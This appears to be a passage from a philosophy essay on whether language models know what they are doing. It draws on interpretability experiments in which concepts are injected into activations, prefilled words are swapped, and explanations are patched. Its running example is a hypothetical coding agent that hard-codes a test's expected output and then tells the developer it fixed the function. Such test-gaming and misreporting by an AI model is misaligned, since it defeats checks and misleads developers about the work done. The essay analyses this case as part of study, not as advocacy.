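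An edited reading can be a convenient way to specify a new state, much as a doctor might use a scan to decide where to operate. The scan is still an observation of the patient, even though the operation changes what it showed.

### What the test misses

The test looks for what happens to one thing when experimenters change another, so it can detect only efficient causes. If Anscombe means a formal cause by "cause", an agent's understanding can make its action what it is without changing any of the agent's movements.

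An agent could write the same line, returning 21, in two different runs. In one it is cheating. In the other it is writing a temporary stand-in to check that the test script works, and it plans to write the real function afterwards. If experimenters swapped one understanding for the other, the line would stay the same, so the test would show no effect. Yet the agent would be doing something different, just as Vashti would if she cracked the same egg for an omelette. Recording more of the run would help tell the two apart, because only the agent with the stand-in will come back to replace it. But if someone stopped both runs right after the line, the actions would still differ even though the code was identical.

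Adapting a question of Wittgenstein's, Schwenkler asks what would be left of an intentional action if we subtracted the agent's knowledge of what they were doing. On the efficient reading, the same kind of movement might be left, with a different cause or none. On the formal reading, nothing is left that counts as that action. Anscombe compares actions to writing in this respect. Chalk marks make up a sentence only because there is such a thing as asking what they say, whereas a bag of apples would be a bag of apples even if no one ever asked what it weighed. An experiment that treats the action as a fixed outcome, measurable whatever the agent understands, sets the formal reading aside from the start.

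The test can also give a positive result too easily. Davidson's climber would pass, because without the wish to be rid of his companion he would have held on.

Even so, the colleague's reading fails on either interpretation of "cause". The agent's code doesn't respond to the words in the file, and those words don't give the code its order of means and ends. On the combined view that *Practical Knowledge* attributes to Anscombe, practical knowledge has to be a cause in both senses.

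### Knowledge that comes from an intention or from a display

Sarah Paul can accept the first premise as worded, even though her account is inferential. On her account, people work out what they are doing from what they intend, so their knowledge derives from the intention, which helps to produce the action, and not from the action itself. The agent with the tool differs from Paul's agents at an earlier stage, since it has to learn what it intends from a reading. If people know their intentions by forming them, the agent lacks the starting point for Paul's inference.

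Schwenkler's account is harder to accommodate. When the man at the pump learns from a display that the level of poison is rising, his knowledge derives from what he is doing to the water, but Schwenkler still calls it practical. He supports this with Brian O'Shaughnessy's distinction between perceiving one's own action and being an observer of it. An observer treats the event as taking its own course and waits to learn some fact from it. A woman threading a needle watches her fingers closely, but she does so to get the thread through. O'Shaughnessy thinks that if she tried to adopt the observer's attitude, either her observation would "skid over the surface of the act" or the act would begin to come to a standstill.

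If Schwenkler is right, the first premise is false, and we can't conclude that knowledge is observational just because it derives from its object. We have to ask what the knower uses the knowledge for. This helps the agent's case, because the agent might use a reading in ways the colleague can't.

But Schwenkler also requires that the thing known be within the knower's power, and this condition supports a narrower version of the argument. Vashti must know that something is an egg to crack an egg intentionally, but this knowledge is speculative because she has no power to make things into eggs or stop them from being eggs. Similarly, the model has already computed an activation by the time anyone can read it, so the agent has no more power over it than Vashti has over whether something is an egg. The agent's knowledge of that activation therefore can't be practical, however useful it may be.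 This argument doesn't cover the next line of code, which the agent may still be able to change.

### Reports that use the machinery of action

According to the second premise, the state comes first and the reading comes from it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a similar order in ordinary self-explanation. A model explains its answer in a further computation, which starts from text that already includes the answer. This computation may never use the state that produced the answer, and the model could instead make up a plausible story. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the model used that state. If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the state in question may have played no part in the explanation, or may have shaped it without being mentioned.

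However, a model could learn to explain its behaviour with the same machinery that produces the behaviour, and some evidence suggests that this happens. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. They took the correct explanations from the behaviour of the original model, $\mathcal{M}_0$, and minimised

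$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the explanation $e$ in reply to the question $q$. The second penalises it for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The model's answers still shifted a little, so some of the explanations it had been trained on no longer matched its behaviour. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it explained its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, though it had never been trained on an explanation based on that behaviour. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgments about people's stories and 63 per cent for refusals of requests.

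To find out why, Guo and colleagues patched activations between pairs of questions that had the same hint but led to different answers. They made each patch twice, once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining, and measured how far it moved the output:

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{u'}}{\ell_u - \ell_{u'}}$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the model's raw output score on the input that supplied the activation, $\ell_{u'}$ is the score on the input that received it, and $\ell_{\text{patched}}$ is the score after the patch. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully carried over the first input's score. Patches that moved the answers also tended to move the explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new one, the correlation was 0.527. Some correlation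 is expected because answering and explaining both start from the same question, but that can't account for the difference between the two models.

These results are evidence against the idea that an explanation is a separate story made up afterwards. When a woman says "I'm opening the window," the same intention leads her to speak and to move her arm, and Guo and colleagues' model may be doing something similar.

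But their experiment corresponds to the top row of the table. They changed a shared state and found that both the answer and the explanation changed, but they didn't test whether changing what the model took itself to be doing would change its answer. When further training on other data altered the model's behaviour, its explanations followed without new labels. A shared mechanism is compatible with practical knowledge, and perhaps necessary for it, but an observer closely connected to what it observes could have one too.

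The objection also applies less to readings than to explanations that a model gives in its own run. A copy used as an explainer has the same kind of machinery as the agent, but only the agent runs the process that writes the code. The copy receives one activation from that process after the agent has computed it.

Unaided self-reports raise another difficulty for the second premise. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking models to rate their own emotional states with a number disturbs those states. The ratings mostly reflected the state after the question, so it would be wrong to treat them as measurements of a state that was already there. This doesn't make the ratings practical knowledge. Someone who is slightly annoyed may become more annoyed when asked about it, but the change comes from the question rather than from her understanding of what she is doing. A reading avoids this problem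 because the colleague can save the activation before asking anything.

### Statements that commit a model

According to the third premise, a reading is at fault if it doesn't fit the activation. But when some of a model's other statements don't match what it does, the fault seems to lie in the action. Suppose the agent writes "I will now write a general solution", which becomes part of the text the agent continues from. If it then writes a line that returns 21, the mistake is in the code, and the developer can complain that the agent didn't do what it said.

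There is also evidence that instructions can control a model's activations. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and found that its activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told it not to think about them. The model's control was imperfect, since the concept often remained above its usual level even when the model had been told to avoid it. If the model had been told to think about aquariums and its activations had contained no trace of them, the model would have failed to follow the instruction, but the instruction wouldn't have been false.

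An instruction or an announcement can play this role because it comes before the states it is meant to govern and reaches the model as text. A reading comes after the activation it describes, and when the two do not match in training, the explainer is changed rather than the activation.

The same words can be both a reading and a plan. Suppose the agent copies "hard-code the expected output" from a reading into its plan. The words are still accurate or inaccurate about the earlier activation, but now the agent can also follow them or fail to. If they misdescribe the activation but the agent carries them out, the reading was false and the plan succeeded. The third premise is true of the words as a reading, whatever else the agent does with them.

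### Access without an intermediary

Someone might accept all of this for the colleague and still think that the agent is different, because its case looks more like having a state than observing one. People observe things through light, sound or instruments. An explainer doesn't need a picture of the activation, because the experimenter puts the activation itself into its computation. If the explainer is a copy of the target, it also processes that activation much as the target would.

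In practice, the reading passes through several intermediaries. Someone chooses a layer and a token, a program copies the vector, and a prompt determines the kind of description produced. The agent that receives the result is much like Song and colleagues' patient with the thermometer. As the swap case showed, the tool would work just as well on someone else's state.

Suppose a model could report its earlier activations accurately through attention alone, without intermediaries, and could do so more reliably and with less computation than any outsider. It would then be introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition. It would not be observing itself if "observation" implies a sense organ or an instrument. But its knowledge might still be like a person's knowledge of where her limbs are, which is direct but does not cause them to be there. Removing the intermediaries would therefore not make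 the model's knowledge practical.

### If people interpret themselves too

All four premises contrast the model with people who know what they are doing without observing themselves. Sceptics have long denied that people have such knowledge, at least of their own minds. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves in the same ways, in principle, as they find out about others, and that any remaining difference comes from how much relevant evidence they have.

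Psychologists later found that people often misreport the causes of their behaviour. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Peter Carruthers built these ideas into a theory in his book *The Opacity of Mind*, and a reviewer called him Ryle's heir. Carruthers (2011) presents the theory in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, where he says that the faculty we use to work out what others think and want also provides all our knowledge of our own beliefs, intentions and decisions. Peters (2014) explains in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* that this faculty has more evidence in our own case, including feelings, mental images and inner speech. We interpret ourselves so quickly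 that we don't notice we are doing it.

Much of the evidence comes from people who confidently attribute the wrong attitudes to themselves. In one experiment, researchers flashed the word "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. He got up and left the testing van. When they asked why, he said he was going to the house to get a Coke. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it.

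These results do less damage to Anscombe's account than they first appear to. The shoppers knew that they were choosing stockings. They were wrong about what had caused them to prefer one pair, not about what they were aiming at. The patient knew that he was walking out of the van. If he had then gone to the house and fetched a Coke, he would have been doing that from then on, whatever had made him stand up. Two other experiments that Carruthers uses come closer to Anscombe's subject. In one, people couldn't tell finger movements they had decided to make from movements the experimenters had caused by stimulating the brain. In the other, people who had been led to think about an action beforehand claimed to have intended an effect they had not produced.

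Peters sympathises with the theory but describes a patient it has difficulty explaining. In anarchic hand syndrome, a person's hand carries out complex actions that she can't control. One woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and grabbed her brother's ice cream, which embarrassed her. If people learn their intentions by interpreting their behaviour, we might expect her to make up an intention to explain what the hand did. Patients with utilization behaviour use whatever is in front of them, for instance brushing their teeth in a doctor's office, and see nothing odd about it. Carruthers could say that the interpreting faculty is intact in the first disorder and damaged in the second. But one patient had the first disorder in his left hand and the second in his right, and a single faculty can't be both intact and damaged. The case is suggestive, but it is only one patient,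 and the faculty might receive different signals from each hand.

Keith Frankish proposes a compromise in *How we know our conscious minds* (2009), arguing that people interpret their unconscious thoughts but introspect their conscious ones. Carruthers rejects this partly because he thinks conscious inner speech never amounts to a decision. A smoker may say to himself, "I'll stop smoking." The sentence won't change what he does unless he also understands it, takes it to apply to him and has decided to carry it out. Carruthers thinks the decision is the unconscious state that settles the matter and leads to action, and that the smoker knows about it only by interpretation.

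So even Carruthers must distinguish a state that produces an action from a person's knowledge of that state. The intervention test would still separate the two. If someone changed the smoker's decision, he would light a cigarette. If they changed only his interpretation of that decision, he would still not smoke, but he might sincerely tell his friends something false.

Anscombe's claim that a single thing can be both the knowledge and the cause would have to be given up. The decision would cause the action, and knowledge of the action would come from a separate interpretation that causes nothing. A reading would still be observational, but so would people's knowledge of their own intentions, so the agent with the tool would lack nothing that people have. It might even have better evidence, since people can't inspect the states behind their decisions.

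The two kinds of mistake would also remain distinct. A woman who decides to press Button A and presses Button B has made a mistake in her performance. If she decided on B, pressed B, and now sincerely says that she decided on A, her performance was fine and her interpretation is wrong. On Carruthers's view she could make either mistake, and she would need different evidence to discover each.

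## Whether models know what they meant to say without such a tool

Reading its own activations could restore the coding agent's practical knowledge only if the agent had some to begin with. So it matters what models can report about their plans without any tool. A model would need a plan before it acts, and its report would have to depend on that plan in the right way.

### Plans that form before the words

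A language model writes one token at a time, but experiments show that it sometimes prepares for words further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines latent planning as having an internal representation that both causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept and shapes the text leading up to it so that the word fits. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it and not "a". In the Qwen-3 models that planned, the paper found features that represented "accountant" and caused the model to write "an". The ability grew with model size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

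Models can also settle on a topic. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave models open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. A model trained for conversation kept returning to a few topics, while the base model, which had only learned to predict text, spread its answers much more widely. The researchers then started the answer themselves, with a prefill such as "Haggis is", and measured the model's uncertainty about each later token by its entropy:

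$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If one of two possible tokens has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06, and if both have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The conversational model's entropy was higher when "Haggis is" followed the open-ended request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The base model's entropy was lower after the open-ended request. So the conversational model had apparently chosen another food, and the prefill conflicted with that choice.

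A model may be unable to state such a plan. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* trained probes on activations from before the first token of an answer. The probes recovered more about the coming answer, such as its length or which option the model would choose, than the models could when asked. Models can still predict themselves to some extent. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to give one word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer they would write, without letting them reason in writing. The models were right between 38 and 60 per cent of the time. Across this and three other tasks, they generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Binder and colleagues had found the same in models given special training.

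However, a correct prediction of one's own words need not express an intention. In Anscombe's example, a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting correctly from how little she has studied, without intending to fail.

### Calling these states intentions

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, distinguished beliefs from intentions much as Anscombe distinguished the detective's list from the shopper's. A belief is supposed to match the facts, while an intention changes what someone does until the facts match it. By this standard, the feature for "accountant" is closer to an intention, because it leads the model to produce the word rather than recording one already in the text.

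Williams's paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* compares two kinds of representation in language models against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. The representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ones. Williams suspects there may be no clean yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions, because intention may be a cluster of features, and a state can have only some of them.

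Commitment is one of those features. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes an intention as a state that an agent with limited resources commits to for future action. The agent can carry it out in many ways as circumstances change. It isn't clear that a model's choice of topic involves this much commitment. When someone else began the answer with "Haggis is", the model became less certain about how to continue (its entropy rose), but that doesn't show that it tried to return to its own topic.

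Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention without mentioning inner plans. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent that does $a$ intends the outcome $o$ if some other action $a'$ would become just as good for the agent once $a'$ was guaranteed to cause $o$ as well. Roughly,

$$U(a' \mid a' \text{ is guaranteed to cause } o) \geq U(a)$$

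where $U$ is how good the agent expects the result to be. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

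The definition can help distinguish which descriptions of the coding agent's action match what it intends. If the agent would be just as willing to write a general solution given a guarantee that it would pass the test, then it hard-coded the answer in order to pass the test. A guarantee that the general solution would also give wrong counts for other dates would give the agent no reason to switch, so it doesn't intend to leave the function broken. This is much like Anscombe's suggestion of telling the man at the pump that the poison is old and watching what he does.

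But an agent could satisfy this definition without being able to say anything about what it was doing. Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentional action and from intentions as mental states. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would still start from behaviour, because they think that attempts to match internal representations with beliefs or intentions are too fragile. That may be the best way to find out what an agent is trying to achieve, but finding out whether the agent's own statements come from whatever drives its behaviour requires experiments on the model's activations.

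### A word that someone else chose

Lindsey ran such an experiment on Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind as it read. He then prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

This reply is correct, but a model could arrive at it in more than one way. It could reread the conversation and judge that "bread" is a strange response to the sentence, as any other reader could. Or it could use what it had computed before the word appeared, including what it had been about to say. Lindsey treats these as ends of a range, since a model can draw on anything from the raw text to a late stage of its earlier processing.

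To test whether the earlier processing mattered, he changed it without changing the text. He made a vector for "bread" by asking the model to tell him about bread, saving the activation from just before it began to reply, and subtracting the average of activations collected the same way for other words. At that point the model was about to talk about bread, so adding the vector might make it seem that the model had planned to say the word. He then added the vector to the activations at the original sentence, before the prefilled word. He did this for 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply treated the word as an accident. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.1.

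| Vector added | Where Lindsey added it | How often the model called the word an accident |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | usually |
| the prefilled word | at the sentence, before the word | significantly less often |
| a random other word | at the sentence, before the word | more often than with the matching vector |
| the prefilled word | at the follow-up question, after the word | no similar reduction |

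The random vectors show that the effect depends on the vector matching the word, not on interference in general. Timing also matters, because injecting the vector at the follow-up question did not work. If the vector had only made the model more likely to accept "bread", it should have worked there too. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector had not erased what the model had read.

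The effect was strongest slightly past the halfway point of the network. It was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, though many of the others showed it to some degree.

When Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. It gave one such reason confidently, but with "bread" it seemed to recognise that its reason was bizarre and withdrew the claim. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers invented reasons in much the same way, though they had chosen the stockings themselves.

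Lindsey's results are good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as on the text. They don't establish that the vector worked as a plan to say "bread". It may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a natural response. The copying test counts against the idea that the model misread the sentence, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still represent it as related to bread.

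*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found this kind of confusion in a model that handles images, which can mistake an injected vector for part of its input. When the picture was plain grey, the model correctly reported an injected concept as a thought in 34.7 per cent of trials. When it had processed a real photograph through at least its first 25 layers, it did so in below 3 per cent of trials, and in 69 to 77 per cent it reported that the concept was visible in the picture.

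### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must run inside the network, and the report must draw on an internal representation of that state. The last criterion is hard to test. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model until it is about to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The stimulation alone could make the model answer "I am thinking about love", without the model first forming a representation of its own state.

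Lindsey admits that he has no direct evidence that models meet this last criterion. To test for it indirectly, he told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A vector for "dust" might make a model say "dust", but it shouldn't by itself make the model say that it has noticed something unexpected.

When the injection used the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed it and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have found out by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

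Most attempts failed, and some of the failures resemble the coding agent's message to the developer. In one, the injected concept "ocean" affected the model's words without the model recognising it. The model denied detecting any thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

A denial like this may hide something the model has registered internally. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model denied the injection, but the logit lens revealed signs of detection in the middle of the network, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's choices among nine concepts also carried more information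 about which one the researchers had injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model still often chose the wrong one.

### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately, testing 821 concepts on two large open models. Across layers, Qwen3-235B detected at most 53.9 per cent of injections and named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. These percentages exclude garbled and irrelevant answers. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection.

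The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8 per cent) were "apple". Wrong names appeared after about 12 words of the reply, while correct ones tended to come later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it detected injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. They conclude that the models name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection pushes them to talk about it.

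Even the detection figures need some correction. In one control, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen, showed it a conversation with a different model, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about this, but for injections at many layers, it said yes as often as it did when asked about itself. At those layers, the injection seems to make Qwen say yes to this kind of question regardless of which model the question is about.

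At other layers, mostly early ones, Qwen detected injections in itself much more often than it reported them in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence of direct access to its own states, but lost confidence after finding that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at those layers was low too. With a short prompt about another model, the gap was much smaller but did not disappear. At one of the best settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are well below its rate of detecting real injections at that setting, so a tendency to agree doesn't fully explain its reports.

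The models may be detecting anything irregular, rather than injections specifically. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also warns that injections can push models towards answering "yes", which makes them seem better at detecting injections than they are.

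Practical knowledge requires much more than noticing that something is unusual. If the coding agent noticed only that its processing was odd, it could not answer the question "Why?", because it would have no description of what it was doing. The prefill test is easier in this respect because the word is already in the conversation, so the model only has to judge whether it fits.

### Reporting what one gives weight to

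Models may be better at reporting lasting features of how they decide. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. In simplified form, the value of an option is

$$V = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

where $x_i$ is how the option scores on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that attribute matters. If the options were flats, for instance, a model might have learned to give ceiling height twice as much weight as distance from a station. As Lindsey reports, the models could then describe their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training improved their descriptions further.

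Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge of what people prefer, so the result is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than a plausible explanation of a single choice would be. But Singh and colleagues, like Plunkett and colleagues, point out that the reports could come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from watching a decision as it happens. The agent in the working-days case, for example, could know that it gives great weight to passing tests without knowing that it was hard-coding the answer to this one.

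### Swapping the plan after the answer

The prefill experiment has a close successor from 2026, in which G. and Lindsey used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. They acknowledge that their models are well behind the most capable ones. Claude models released since Opus 4.1 might do better or might use different mechanisms.

G. and Lindsey told the model to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. In attention, each layer stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to determine which positions to draw information from, and the values contain that information. To change the model's plan, they replaced the keys and values at the user's request with those from a different request, leaving the text unchanged.

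In one version, the model chose a food freely and correctly reported that no one had prefilled its answer. The researchers then swapped in the keys and values from a request to describe haggis, and the model reported that someone had prefilled its answer, although it had written every word itself. They could produce this false report in all eight topics they tried, including sports, inventions and philosophers.

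The reverse also worked. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open-ended request, the model detected the prefill, but it stopped doing so after they swapped in the keys and values from the request about haggis. Across five subjects, the swap lowered the probability that the model would report a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the other.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to assess it. So the model seems to compare its answer with its stored plan only when it has to report on that answer. This comparison also appears to be separate from the process that makes the model less certain about what to write next after surprising text. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the directions representing surprise and entropy and a part that didn't.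 The first part left the model's verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect.

### A record of the plan, or the plan itself

These results fit two different accounts of how a model knows what it meant to say. On the first, which we can call the *record* account, the plan leaves traces in the activations, and the model later compares the text with those traces. Lindsey suggests that certain parts of the attention system do this by responding when the word in the text matches the word the model had been about to produce. The model would then be like a woman who checks her diary to see what she had planned for Tuesday. She needs no one's help and may be very reliable, but she is observing a plan that already exists, with the diary serving as her memory.

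On the *expression* account, a model can say what it meant without looking anything up. If a woman says "table" by mistake and corrects herself with "I meant 'chair'", she doesn't normally consult a record of her intention. The intention that should have led her to say "chair" now leads her to say that this is what she meant. Similarly, the state that prepared a model to say one word could directly lead it to say later that it hadn't meant to say another. In a similar result, Guo and colleagues found that patches that changed a model's answers also changed its explanations of them.

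On the record account, the "intention" Lindsey planted was a false record. The model consulted it in good faith, got a false result, and invented an explanation, as we might expect of someone who finds an unfamiliar diary entry in her own handwriting and tries to make sense of it. On the expression account, the planted vector gave the model a new intention, or something like one, and "I meant to say that" expressed it. The model would then be right about what it was set to say, even though outside interference had set it that way.

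But the model would still be wrong about what it did. "Bread" appeared because Lindsey wrote it, and it would have appeared whatever the model intended. If a woman intends to raise her arm and someone else lifts it at that moment, her arm moves as she intended, but she hasn't raised it. So the planted vector can't have given the model practical knowledge of saying "bread" on either account, because nothing in the model caused the word. It could at most have given the model knowledge of an intention.

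For Llama, the evidence favours the record account. Once the model had freely chosen a food and finished writing about it, it had already carried out its plan. An agent that had known what it was doing throughout shouldn't come to think that someone else wrote its answer just because an experimenter altered an earlier trace. The separate mechanisms also support the record account. If the model's grasp of what it was doing were practical, we would expect the state behind its report to guide the writing too. But in Llama, the comparison seems to happen only when the model has to report, and it doesn't depend on the surprise signal that affects how the model continues. This evidence isn't decisive, because entropy is a crude measure of guidance and the model's plan could guide its writing in other ways.

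The evidence about Claude is thinner. In Opus 4.1, injecting a concept at the layer about two-thirds of the way through worked best for getting the model to report what it was "thinking" about, but didn't make it accept a prefilled word. This suggests that the two kinds of report use different machinery, but it doesn't show whether either shares machinery with the plans that control what Claude writes.

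When a model disowns "bread", it treats the word as the mistake and keeps to what it had meant to say, like a person who presses Button B when she meant to press Button A. This favours the expression account, but the record account can explain it too. Someone who finds an unexpected purchase on a receipt may call the purchase a mistake after checking her old shopping list.

A better test would examine the model while it is acting. Experimenters could change its plan partway through a free answer, ask what it was doing, and then let it continue. If the plan produced the report, the report and the rest of the answer should change together. They could also insert a word that conflicted with the plan and see whether the model went back to correct it without being asked. In both prefill experiments, the model is instead asked about words already on the page, which it can no longer do anything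 about.

They also ask about the action under a very narrow description. In the working-days case, the developer could point to the new line and ask, "Did you mean to write that?" The agent might correctly say yes, either by consulting a record or by expressing its plan, and still describe its action as fixing the function.

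## Whether a reading can become practical knowledge

A reading can give the coding agent a new description of its action, "hard-code the expected output". The agent gets this description by observation, but people often act on what they learn about themselves by observation. A man whose wife tells him that he is about to interrupt her again may stay quiet, or he may interrupt her anyway, this time on purpose. So the agent might begin with observational knowledge and end with practical knowledge, depending on what it does with the reading.

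### Discovering an attitude or making up one's mind

Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge suggests what would have to change. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, separates theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. A reading of the coding agent's activation would answer another of Moran's theoretical questions, "What is it that I was about to do?"

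If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky and not at evidence about herself. In Moran's terms, "Do I believe it will rain?" is *transparent* to "Will it rain?", because she treats the question about her mind as a question about the weather. He calls a statement of an attitude reached in this way an *avowal*. If she relied instead on the kind of evidence she would use to judge what someone else believes, she would be making a *self-attribution*.

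Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains that looking at the sky can tell a person whether she believes it will rain only if her reasons for expecting rain determine whether she expects it. If they do, she settles what she believes by settling whether it will rain. The method fails for a phobia, which can survive the discovery that there is no danger. Moran therefore treats this transparency as something a person achieves, not something logic guarantees.

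A person can answer "Do I intend to do this?" by asking "Shall I do this?" and weighing reasons for doing it. Antonia Peacocke, in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, agrees that people can attribute an intention to themselves by deciding to act, but thinks this doesn't fully explain why the result is knowledge. She adds that people can control what kind of attitude they take up in conscious thought, and know which kind it is when they do so. For example, a woman who decides to leave, rather than just imagining it, knows that she is deciding.

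### The patient and the gambler

In one of Moran's examples, a patient in psychoanalysis comes to accept, from her analyst's explanations and her own behaviour, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she considers whether this person betrayed her, she concludes that they did not, so she can attribute the feeling to herself but can't avow it.

Moran imagines someone who could read her own mind as if by telepathy, instantly and without error, and argues she might still be unable to speak for her feelings. More evidence about herself wouldn't help her. The same would be true of an agent whose explainer gave it perfect self-attributions. Victoria McGeer similarly holds that people have special authority about their own minds because they can shape their own states, not because they describe them more accurately.

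Moran takes another example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A gambler sees that gambling is ruining him and resolves to stop, but he has broken many such resolutions. When he declares "I'm not going", nobody believes him. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, says that the gambler isn't speaking from knowledge, because what he says isn't true. He has made up his mind, but his decision has too little effect on what he does. The coding agent could fail like the patient, by having a true reading that it can't avow, or like the gambler, by announcing a decision that its code doesn't follow.

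### Objections from Carman and Corbí

Taylor Carman objects that Moran has an overly intellectual view of people's attitudes, treating them as products of reflection or deliberation. He finds this implausible and thinks Moran's main argument doesn't need it. Jane Heal makes the related point that factors beyond our control form much of our minds.

In reply to Heal, Moran accepts that people form most of their beliefs without deliberating, and says they would otherwise have too few beliefs to cope with the world. He claims only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion on the basis of reasons. Even beliefs that seem automatic can respond to reasons. Someone who looks round a kitchen can't help believing that the things they see are there, but they might stop believing it if they learned they were in an experiment where what they saw wasn't real. Moran's idea of reason is also broad enough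 to cover a dancer who follows the music, because a dancer can go wrong and recover.

This answers much of Carman's objection, largely by agreeing with it. It also makes Moran's account easier to apply to a language model. The agent wouldn't have to deliberate in writing before every line of code, as long as its code would change if it recognised a good reason against what it was doing.

Josep Prades gives the example of someone who calmly eats a chocolate cake against their own best reasons and knows what they are doing. Moran agrees that a weak-willed person can know what they are doing while they act. The gambler at the table knows he is gambling, though he can no longer know what he will do later by deciding it now. An agent could therefore think it ought not to hard-code the answer, hard-code it anyway, and still have practical knowledge of doing so.

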